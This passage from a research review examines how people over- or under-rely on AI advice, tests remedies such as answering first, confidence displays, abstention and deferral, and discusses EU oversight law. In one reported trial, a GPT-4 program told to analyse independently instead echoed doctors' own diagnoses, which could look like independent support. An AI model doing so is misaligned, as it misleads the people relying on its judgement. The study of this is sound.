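Unusual patients worried clinicians more often. In nine studies, they doubted that a program's numbers could adequately describe a complex patient, especially one with several illnesses. A heart specialist accepted that a prediction described past patients but objected that "this guy is different". Clinicians sometimes set the advice aside because the program could not take account of something important about the patient, which is right if the missing fact changes the best treatment. But nearly every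 patient differs from the average in some way, and clinicians may give a difference too much weight, as the bail judges seem to have done with a missing telephone number.

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed intensive-care teams in four hospitals. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four real patients with sepsis. A program gave them different kinds of information, such as a patient's risk of dying, what earlier doctors had done in similar cases or a recommended treatment.

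The doctors saw most promise for AI in complicated or atypical cases. In straightforward cases, they already knew from guidelines what to do and wanted a program only to confirm it. But they also doubted that the AI could understand atypical patients. One doctor, who thought a patient's kidneys were failing because of liver disease, said there was not yet enough data for an AI to choose treatments for people with both this condition and sepsis.

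The doubt was reasonable. The program based its output on the 100 past patients it rated most similar, and the researchers had deliberately picked patients it classed as unusual. When a patient is unlike anyone in the data, even the closest matches may not be very close. Doctors therefore have the most reason both to consult the program and to doubt its answer in unusual cases, so it is consistent for them to consult it more often while trusting each answer less.

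The doctors rejected many suggestions. They rarely accepted one that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after something surprising in the output led them to reassess the patient. But in one case the program seems to have influenced them by bringing an option to mind. For this patient, every version of the program mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw the program, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them, while only one of the six doctors without it considered them. A study that gives doctors a fixed list of answers would not show this effect.

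### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

Interviews and experiments both show that some confident people ignore advice. The evidence on wrong advice is less consistent. In the mammogram experiment, an AI's wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, while the Allegheny workers investigated high-risk families about as often when the program wrongly displayed a low score. One likely reason is that the workers had information the score did not reflect, whereas the radiologists and the AI judged the same image. Another is that the wrong suggestions in the experiment were deliberate, while most of the faulty scores in Allegheny County were close to correct.

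The intensive-care doctors seem far less willing to change their minds than the colonoscopy doctors, who switched in most of their disagreements with an AI, though not always because of it. A growth has one correct label, but several treatments may be defensible for a patient with sepsis, so an intensive-care doctor can disagree with a program without believing that either is wrong. Someone who has just explained a plan aloud may also be reluctant to drop it.

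Clinicians say that they discount a program's advice on unusual cases. In experiments with other participants, however, people corrected an algorithm too little on cases unlike its training data, and in one experiment they relied on it more. Clinicians may be better at this because they know their patients and their field, or they may be describing the occasions they remember. People are not always good judges of what has influenced them. Several doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' study agreed with the program's output but denied that it had affected their decision, and the researchers did not count those cases as influence. The doctors saw only complex patients, so it is unclear whether they would have followed the program more or less on ordinary ones.

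## Tests of ways to improve human review

People often correct a program too little in the cases where it is least reliable. An organization can respond by changing when reviewers see the program's advice, what they see with it, or which cases they review. Researchers have tested all three kinds of remedy, but mostly on ordinary cases. The hardest test is whether a remedy helps an unsure reviewer with an unusual case. For example, a doctor may be unable to make out a growth filmed with a new camera model, while the program advising the doctor learned from pictures taken with older models.

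### Answering before the advice appears

Reviewers who must record their own answer before seeing the algorithm's advice have to examine the case, and the advice cannot anchor them as they do. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own answer towards an adviser's, and that this reluctance usually protects independent judgement. The same reluctance also makes people keep poor first answers, and answering twice takes longer.

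Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared using AI before and after giving one's own answer in a randomized trial with 70 doctors in the United States. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. One group could use a customized version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group first answered with ordinary resources such as Google, then gave their answers to the program, which returned its own analysis and a comparison with theirs.

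| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% | not reported |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI from the start | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

Doctors did better with the AI whether they used it from the start or answered first. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient's care most directly. Doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case. That difference could also be due to chance, though it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure.

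This trial was a poor test of whether answering before seeing the AI's answer protects doctors from anchoring on it. The AI scored higher than the doctors, so anchoring on its answers would usually have improved their scores. Answering first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the overall scores do not separate those cases from the rest.

Answering before seeing the algorithm's suggestion gives only partial protection against bad advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined an experiment in which people forecast how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release, then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. People's first forecast was more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time. In 32% of those cases, or about one in nine of all forecasts, people made their forecast worse after seeing the algorithm's.

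In the doctors' trial, the researchers instructed the program to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it seems not to have done so. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, when the program answered second, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. An unsure doctor could easily mistake this repetition for independent support. A system could avoid the problem by producing its answer before it receives the doctor's, and hiding it until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

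A doctor who is unsure about a growth will have a weak first answer and may soon abandon it after seeing the algorithm's label. Asking for that answer could still be useful if the doctor also rates their confidence before seeing the label, because advice can remove doubt, as it did in the film experiments. The hospital could then send every low-confidence case to a colleague, even if the doctor feels sure after seeing the label. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

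### Showing the system's confidence or its reasons

A reviewer who sees only a label cannot tell whether another label scored almost as high. Showing a probability gives the reviewer a reason to check some labels more carefully than others, and showing an explanation gives them stated reasons to check.

Cohen and colleagues compared these displays in two further experiments, one with 100 people solving visual puzzles and one with 80 people answering questions from a law school admission test. They assigned 20 people to each display and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. They counted a recovery when a participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

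| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation written by an AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation written by an AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
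| Logic questions | Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from wrong advice more than twice as often as people who saw explanations, but the differences in recovery between displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. People without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so those who saw probabilities may have recovered partly because the display listed the right answer as a close second.

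The result for the logic questions is much firmer. People who read the AI's explanations did significantly better than every other group, and they were the only ones to beat the AI's score of 60%. This is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, while a written account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. But they still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

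In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people named plants and animals in photographs, first alone and then with a ranked list of labels from an AI. People who also saw the probability of each label got 57% right, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. The gain was 7 percentage points for plants, which participants said they knew less about, and 4 points for animals. Participants' confidence hardly changed. Copying the AI's top label every time would have been more accurate, at 59%.

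The gains from showing people a program's confidence depend on that confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, reports an experiment in which 135 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three programs. Showing the best program's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. Showing the worst program's confidence lowered those odds by 23% and raised the odds that people changed their first answer by 56%. The worst program's confidence was also the least accurate guide to whether it was right. The researchers suspect that this misled people, but they could not separate its effect from that of the program's lower accuracy.

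The doctor with the new camera could have the same problem. If the program reports the same confidence for unfamiliar pictures as for ordinary ones, a displayed confidence of 95% would encourage an unsure doctor to accept labels that should carry little weight. In the experiments described earlier, warnings on unusual cases reduced people's errors only because the system could recognize those cases.

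A general warning tells people that the AI can be wrong about any case. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that, in experiments with an imaginary disease, such warnings reduced bias from a faulty AI, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people working alone.

### Withholding advice

A system can also abstain, withholding its advice in cases where the advice is likely to do harm. Identifying these cases is difficult because they depend on the reviewer's accuracy as well as the system's.

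Noti and Chen trained a second program to decide when to show people the algorithm's forecast. They used 6,250 forecasts that 250 people had made about defendants without any advice. The researchers knew how each defendant had behaved after release, so they marked every case in which the algorithm's forecast was closer to the outcome than the person's. The second program learned to predict those cases from the facts about the defendant and both forecasts. When the system is used, people make a forecast first and see the algorithm's only if the second program predicts that it is better.

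The researchers then tested this method with 1,096 people, who each forecast the risk for 50 new defendants. In the table, a forecast of 30% for a defendant who complied counts as a miss of 30 points. The squared score is 1 minus the average squared miss, so a higher score is better.

| When people saw the algorithm's forecast | Average miss | Squared score | How often they accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
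| Never | 44.0 points | 0.719 | |
| Always | 42.2 points | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 42.2 points | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the second program predicted a benefit | 37.8 points | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was closer to the outcome | 34.7 points | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned method beat constant advice on both measures, although it showed people the algorithm's forecast in only 37% of cases. People were also more than twice as willing to accept advice when it did not appear every time. Most of that increase occurred even when the advice appeared at random, so it had little to do with good timing.

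The average miss makes the method look better than it is. About 30% of defendants in the source data broke the terms of their release. If the share was similar in the experiment, forecasting a 0% risk for everyone would have missed by only about 30 points on average, less than any group in the table, without distinguishing between defendants. The squared score penalizes such extreme forecasts more heavily, and on that measure the method's lead over constant advice was only 0.011.

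The training may explain the pattern. When a defendant complies, the lower of two forecasts is always closer to the outcome. About 70% of defendants complied, so the second program could do well by showing the algorithm's forecast mainly when it was lower than the person's. The errors fit this explanation. With the learned method, people wrongly expected trouble from 23% of the defendants who complied, compared with 38% under constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. A court mainly concerned about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

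Another approach is to design advice for cases where people are likely to be unsure. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

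An algorithm designed to be right as often as possible recommended hiring applicants of type E. A version designed for unsure people recommended rejecting them, because most type E applicants outside engineering were bad and participants would probably hire the engineers anyway. Participants who received the second version's advice made the best decisions, better than those of participants without advice and better than the algorithm could have made alone. This advice worked because the designers knew exactly where people would have doubts, and because participants had good reason to feel sure about the engineers. The designers of a colonoscopy program could not count on either condition for a camera that did not yet exist.

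Withholding advice in some cases also affects how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Some received advice every time. Others read that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available." For the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to choose a good option other than the one they had picked, so accepting the advice meant changing their choice.

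| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance among people who thought themselves expert and tended to lower it among the others, though the drop could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people believed they were, not on how accurate their first answers were.

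Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less open to advice more than it made them more open. When their first answer was poor and the AI always advised, their acceptance of advice fell from 57% to 41% during the experiment. When the AI sometimes abstained, the equivalent figure was 61% before the first abstention and 67% afterwards. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion is tiring and that abstention gives people a rest. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this explained only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased.

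The AI abstained at random and its advice was always good, so the experiment shows how people respond when an AI sometimes withholds advice, but not whether a system can choose the right cases to abstain on. Greater acceptance of advice could do harm if a program abstained on some ordinary growths and then confidently mislabelled those filmed with the new camera, because experienced doctors might trust the wrong labels more after seeing it abstain.

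Abstention also requires a system that can recognize when it does not know the answer, and leading language models still often guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Leading models differ widely on this measure, which suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce guessing. The questions test factual knowledge, so the rates may be different for medical images or forecasts.

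If the program abstained on the unfamiliar growth, the doctor would have no label to hide their doubt. Judging by the film experiments, they would be more willing to say "I don't know". That helps the patient only if the doctor can act on that doubt, such as by taking a sample or calling a colleague.

### Leaving some cases to the machine

A system can decide the clear cases itself and pass the rest to a person, instead of advising the person on every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to choose which cases to pass on and tested it on fact-checking.

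Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. The method assumes that the AI is calibrated, which means that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% are true. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who see the AI's probability and then decide for themselves. The AI should decide the statements for which its accuracy is higher than V(x), and a person should decide the rest.

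The designer can estimate V(x) from a single experiment in which people see every probability. The designer doesn't need to know why people trust the AI too little or stop making an effort, because V(x) already includes the effects of these habits. But the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system selected their cases.

To estimate V(x), the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, with a probability from GPT-4o on the screen. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

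| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person sees the probability and decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when its confidence was fairly high. The best cutoffs were 33% and 69%, with people deciding the cases in between. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

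| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, every case | | 73.3% | none |
| People, every case | No assessment of the statement | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, every case | Its probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, every case | One of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI for clear cases, people for the rest | Its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
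| AI for clear cases, people for the rest | Only the average for the cases they receive | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI gave the highest accuracy and more than halved the human work. Showing people the AI's probability for each remaining case added only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy, which could easily be chance. Almost all the benefit came from giving each case to the better judge, rather than from people combining the AI's judgement with their own.

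People did worse than the AI on its clear cases mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. They contrast these participants with the radiologists in the study described earlier, who were not overconfident in their own readings. A hospital might therefore need different dividing lines and staff training from a fact-checking website.

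Cohen and colleagues found a similar advantage when they applied a simple rule to the answers from their puzzle experiment. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the AI's most likely option was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants. They calculated this after the experiment, so the rule still needs to be tested with new participants.

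People add less to accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web. It classified 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. Dividing the cases between people and the AI, with people deciding about 14% of them, would give an estimated 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, because the researchers did not run the experiment again.

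Dividing cases in this way could go badly wrong with the new camera. Suppose the program gives 100 unfamiliar growths a confidence of 95%, but is right about only 60. The system would decide all of them alone and make 40 mistakes, instead of the five implied by its stated confidence. Doctors could not catch any of these mistakes because they would never see the cases. Agarwal and colleagues point out that designers can recalibrate an AI using cases with known answers, and can keep doing so if the cases change slowly. But a new camera can change every picture at once, before anyone has laboratory results to compare with the labels.

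### Asking a second person

An unsure reviewer can also ask a colleague, but a colleague chosen at random may agree with the program. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) proposes choosing someone who is likely to disagree with the program, so that the reviewer hears the case against its advice.

They tested two ways of finding this person, using six physicians' ratings of the quality of 98 images from cervical examinations. One method trains a separate model to predict each physician's ratings and picks the physician most likely to contradict the AI. The other method works because the AI learned from the physicians' past ratings. For each physician, it calculates how the AI's prediction would change if that one physician's ratings had counted slightly more in training, then picks the physician whose ratings would move it furthest in the opposite direction.

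At least one physician disagreed with the others on about two-thirds of the images. For those images, the separate models found someone who disagreed with the AI 64% of the time, compared with 72% for the method based on influence. The influence method also spread the requests more evenly, which matters because a hospital cannot send every difficult case to the same doctor.

The researchers did not test whether these second opinions improve decisions. Someone selected for disagreeing may well be wrong, and their disagreement is weaker evidence than a random colleague's would be. If one physician rates nearly every image as poor, the method will often choose that physician when the AI rates an image as good, but the physician's rating will be little evidence about that particular image. The useful part of such an opinion is probably the reasons given with it.

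For the doctor with the new camera, a colleague who had already used it would be more helpful than one who habitually disagrees. De-Arteaga and colleagues' methods could not identify that colleague from ratings of older pictures, but they can flag a case for a second opinion whenever they predict disagreement, even if the doctor feels too sure to ask for one.

### When neither the reviewer nor the system notices

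Some of these remedies work only if reviewers notice their own doubt, and others only if the system recognizes that a case is unusual.

| Remedy | Must the reviewer notice doubt? | Must the system recognize the unusual case? | What happens if the system is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before the advice | No | No | The reviewer has a separate answer to compare with the advice |
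| Showing confidence | No, though doubt affects the response | Yes | The display makes the wrong advice more persuasive |
| Showing an explanation | No, but they must check it | No | A careful reader may find the faulty step |
| Withholding advice | No | Yes | The advice appears as usual |
| Leaving clear cases to the machine | No | Yes | No person sees the case |
| Second opinion on request | Yes | No | A reviewer who feels sure does not ask |
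| Second opinion when the system predicts disagreement | No | Partly | A colleague sees the case only if the prediction holds for unfamiliar cases |

Paying people for accuracy also depends on doubt, which may be why it did little to restore "I don't know" answers in the film experiments. Remedies that depend on the system still work when a reviewer is overconfident. But they can all fail together, because when the system's confidence is wrongly high, the display is reassuring, the system doesn't abstain, and the case isn't sent to human reviewers. Adding a confidence display to a system that abstains may therefore give little extra protection against errors on images from an unfamiliar camera.

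Recording a first answer is the main safeguard here that works even when reviewers feel no doubt and don't recognize a case as unusual. It can also reveal a problem that nobody noticed in any single case. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a doctor is right about 80% of ordinary growths and the program about 90%. If there are two possible diagnoses and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 26% of growths. If the new camera lowers the doctor's accuracy to 60% and the program's to 50%, they will disagree on 50%. A hospital that compared doctors' first answers with the program's labels would see the increase within days, even if every doctor felt sure and every label came with high confidence. The comparison works only if the program has not seen the doctors' answers, since repeating them would hide the disagreement.

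A jump in disagreement would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the program had failed. Byun and Wilder found a similar signal unreliable when they applied their forecasting rules to new topics. Tracking disagreement would also miss cases where the doctor and the program made the same mistake. In this example, these shared mistakes would rise from 2% of growths to 20%, and each would look like ordinary agreement until a laboratory examined the growth.

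## Legal duties of human oversight and how to check that they are met

European law already restricts some fully automated decisions, and from December 2027 it will require effective human oversight of many AI systems. The rules are clearer about who must provide this oversight than about how to tell whether it works.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some that are part of products such as medical devices. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

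- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since warnings only partly protected people from a faulty AI in the experiments with an imaginary disease. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which most of the bail judges seem to have made.

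*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems operate. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

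None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products (*Article 113*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A program that labels growths during a colonoscopy would probably fall under the later date. Other parts of the Act already apply, including a duty to support the "AI literacy" of staff who work with AI systems (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

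Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But by October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

### When a score amounts to a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

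The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the facts behind her score, and said it only supplied information while its clients made the decisions.

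The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender generally would not be able to explain it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case, which was that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". That shows how often banks refuse applicants with low scores, but not how much the scores influence those decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing the scores, the scores changed five decisions. If they would have refused only 40, the scores changed 55. The bank's records would look the same in both cases unless staff had written down their own judgement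 before seeing the scores.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed revising it, but an early compromise text among member states dropped the revision, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks on the final law are still to come, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

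The GDPR and the AI Act also differ in what they require of the person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human to take part in the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring someone who can watch the system and step in effectively, even if they don't handle every case. An employee who approves each output without looking at it is taking part in the decisions without overseeing them.

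### Can people provide the oversight?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight that such policies require. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize that staff are free to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

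Green finds all three approaches weak. A company can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token human, although the SCHUFA ruling has since made this harder for companies that sell scores. The right to ask for a review afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they override it in the right cases. Green cites evidence that London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. The documents that call for meaningful involvement do not define it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, which most judges and officials can already do.

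Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe. Allegheny County's child-welfare department, for example, said that its program would have few if any unintended adverse effects because workers would use their own discretion. If the workers miss an error, they may take the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the program. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

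*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is more hopeful about oversight than Green, though it is not a direct answer to Green. It defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm rarer and less severe, and treats it as something organizations can achieve with well-designed tools and processes. Success depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. All three conditions favored the Allegheny workers, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the program's errors.

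Both positions hold that the value of oversight depends on evidence about the particular arrangement. They differ on what to do when there is no such evidence. Green would not allow the algorithm to be used, while a more optimistic agency might start using it and improve the review along the way. The bail judges' record supports Green's view that the power to overrule is not enough. It doesn't show that review must fail, because about a tenth of those judges did better than the program.

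### Where review may be weakest

Human review that works on average may still fail the people who need it most. Green notes that one reason to involve a person is that algorithms cannot adapt to novel circumstances. Review should therefore matter most to someone like a loan applicant who has just moved from abroad and has no local credit history. But a loan officer who has seen few such applicants may be unsure, and there is strong evidence that people follow advice more when they are in doubt. The officer might judge ordinary applications independently but adopt the algorithm's score for this one.

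The lender could then truthfully report that its staff often depart from the score, even if they hardly ever do so for unusual applicants. The SCHUFA ruling concerned banks that nearly always refused people with low scores. It does not settle how a court would treat a lender whose staff draw strongly on the score only when they are in doubt.

This may not happen everywhere. The evidence on unusual cases is mixed, and clinicians say they discount a program's advice on atypical patients. The officer may also be right to follow the score if the credit agency has data on thousands of recent immigrants, because the case is then unusual only for the officer. A reviewer's independence is most valuable when the program is likely to be wrong or the reviewer has information that the program lacks.

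People are probably more likely to contest an automated decision when something about their case is unusual. A reviewer who already knows the system's decision may anchor on it, so an organization could give the file to someone who has not seen the decision.

### A check that an organization can run

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is still hard to set clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognize automation bias. One approach is the checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 14 into questions such as whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias, whether overseers know the risks and whether they can override the output. A company could answer yes to all of these without knowing whether its recruiters ever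 reject a wrong recommendation, so it also has to record what they do.

A hospital could check its colonoscopy program like this:

1. Before the program's label appears, doctors record their own diagnosis and how confident they are. The program must not have access to these answers.
2. Someone who doesn't know the doctor's answers marks each case as ordinary or unusual, and says whether it is unusual for the doctor, the program or both.
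3. Doctors see the label and record their final diagnosis.
4. The hospital establishes the right answer from a laboratory result, or from specialists who have not seen the label. It includes some cases where the doctor and the program agreed, because they may have made the same mistake.
5. The hospital calculates the switch rate at each level of confidence, for ordinary and unusual cases, and separately for right and wrong labels.

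The breakdown by confidence helps identify why doctors follow wrong labels. If they do so mainly when they are unsure, they may need a colleague to ask. If they do so just as often when they had felt sure, they may be deferring out of habit or fear of blame, and a colleague's help would probably change little.

The program's real errors may be too rare to study. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, a hospital that reviews 2,000 growths will see about ten errors, and in some of those the doctor's first answer will be wrong too. The hospital can therefore add test cases with labels it knows are wrong. These should be old cases with laboratory results, so no patient's treatment depends on the answer. The wrong labels should resemble the program's real mistakes, because doctors would easily spot absurd ones, and they should be infrequent, because people who see many mistakes become more alert.

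Some of the unusual test cases should have the right label, because otherwise a doctor who rejected every label on an unusual case would get a perfect score. The hospital should also report the test cases separately, since the deliberately wrong labels make the program look less useful than it is.

If the hospital asks doctors for first answers only during the check, they may stick to those answers, and the results will then understate how much the label influences them the rest of the time.

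### A worked example

Suppose the hospital finds 200 disagreements between doctors' first answers and the program's advice. There are only two possible diagnoses, so exactly one side is right each time. Fifty of the disagreements involve growths unlike those in the program's training data.

| | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 150 | 50 |
| Advice was right | 105 | 20 |
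| Doctors switched to right advice | 75 of 105 (71%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Doctors switched to wrong advice | 15 of 45 (33%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Overall switch rate | 60% | 70% |
| Net change in correct decisions | +60 | −5 |

Each switch to right advice adds a correct decision, and each switch to wrong advice removes one. Over all 200 disagreements, the advice produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, so a hospital that looked only at the total would be satisfied and would miss the loss in the unusual cases.

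The overall switch rates don't reveal the problem either. A rate of 70% would be fine if the advice were usually right, but in the unusual disagreements it was right only 40% of the time. Doctors were also twice as likely to follow wrong advice in these disagreements as in ordinary cases.

It helps to compare what the doctors did with two simple rules.

| Correct decisions among the disagreements | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases |
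|---|---|---|
| If doctors had always kept their first answer | 45 | 30 |
| What doctors actually did | 105 | 25 |
| If doctors had always followed the advice | 105 | 20 |

In ordinary cases the program's advice helped the doctors a lot, but they did no better than if they had always followed it. They rejected it 60 times and were right only half the time. In unusual cases they did better than if they had always followed the advice, but worse than if they had ignored it.

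The hospital should therefore stop showing the advice in unusual cases if it can recognize them in time, as it can with a new camera. That would still leave 20 of the 50 diagnoses wrong, so the hospital should also send these cases to a second doctor who has not seen the advice. A specialist who was right in 80% of them would get 40 right. The hospital should also tell the program's provider. Once Article 26 applies, the hospital may be legally required to do so if the problem puts patients at risk.

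A general instruction to trust the program less would be a mistake. If it reduced every kind of switching by a third, the hospital would lose 20 correct decisions in ordinary cases and save fewer than two in unusual ones.

The gap between switch rates of 60% and 70% could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about a fifth of the time even if doctors were equally open to advice in both kinds of case. The net loss of five correct decisions is even less certain, because with only 50 disagreements the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 17 to a gain of about 7.

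The evidence for two other differences is much stronger. The share of advice that was right fell from 70% to 40%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate at which doctors switched to wrong advice rose from 33% to 67%, and a rise that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. So the hospital has good evidence that the program does worse in disagreements over unusual cases and that doctors catch a smaller share of its mistakes there, but not that the advice does more harm than good.

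These calculations treat every disagreement as independent, but if three doctors handled all the unusual cases, one very trusting doctor could have produced most of the pattern. The hospital should also decide how to group the cases before it looks at the results, because someone who tries enough groupings will find an alarming one by luck. Splitting the 50 unusual disagreements by confidence would leave perhaps 25 in each group, and a switch rate of 70% based on 25 cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

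If the hospital really loses one correct decision in every ten unusual disagreements, it would need about 540 such disagreements for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If one case in 20 is unusual and doctors disagree with the program on half of those, it would need more than 20,000 growths to collect that many. Hospitals that use the same program could pool their results. A hospital can also use test cases to measure more quickly how often doctors follow wrong advice, but not how often the program gives it.

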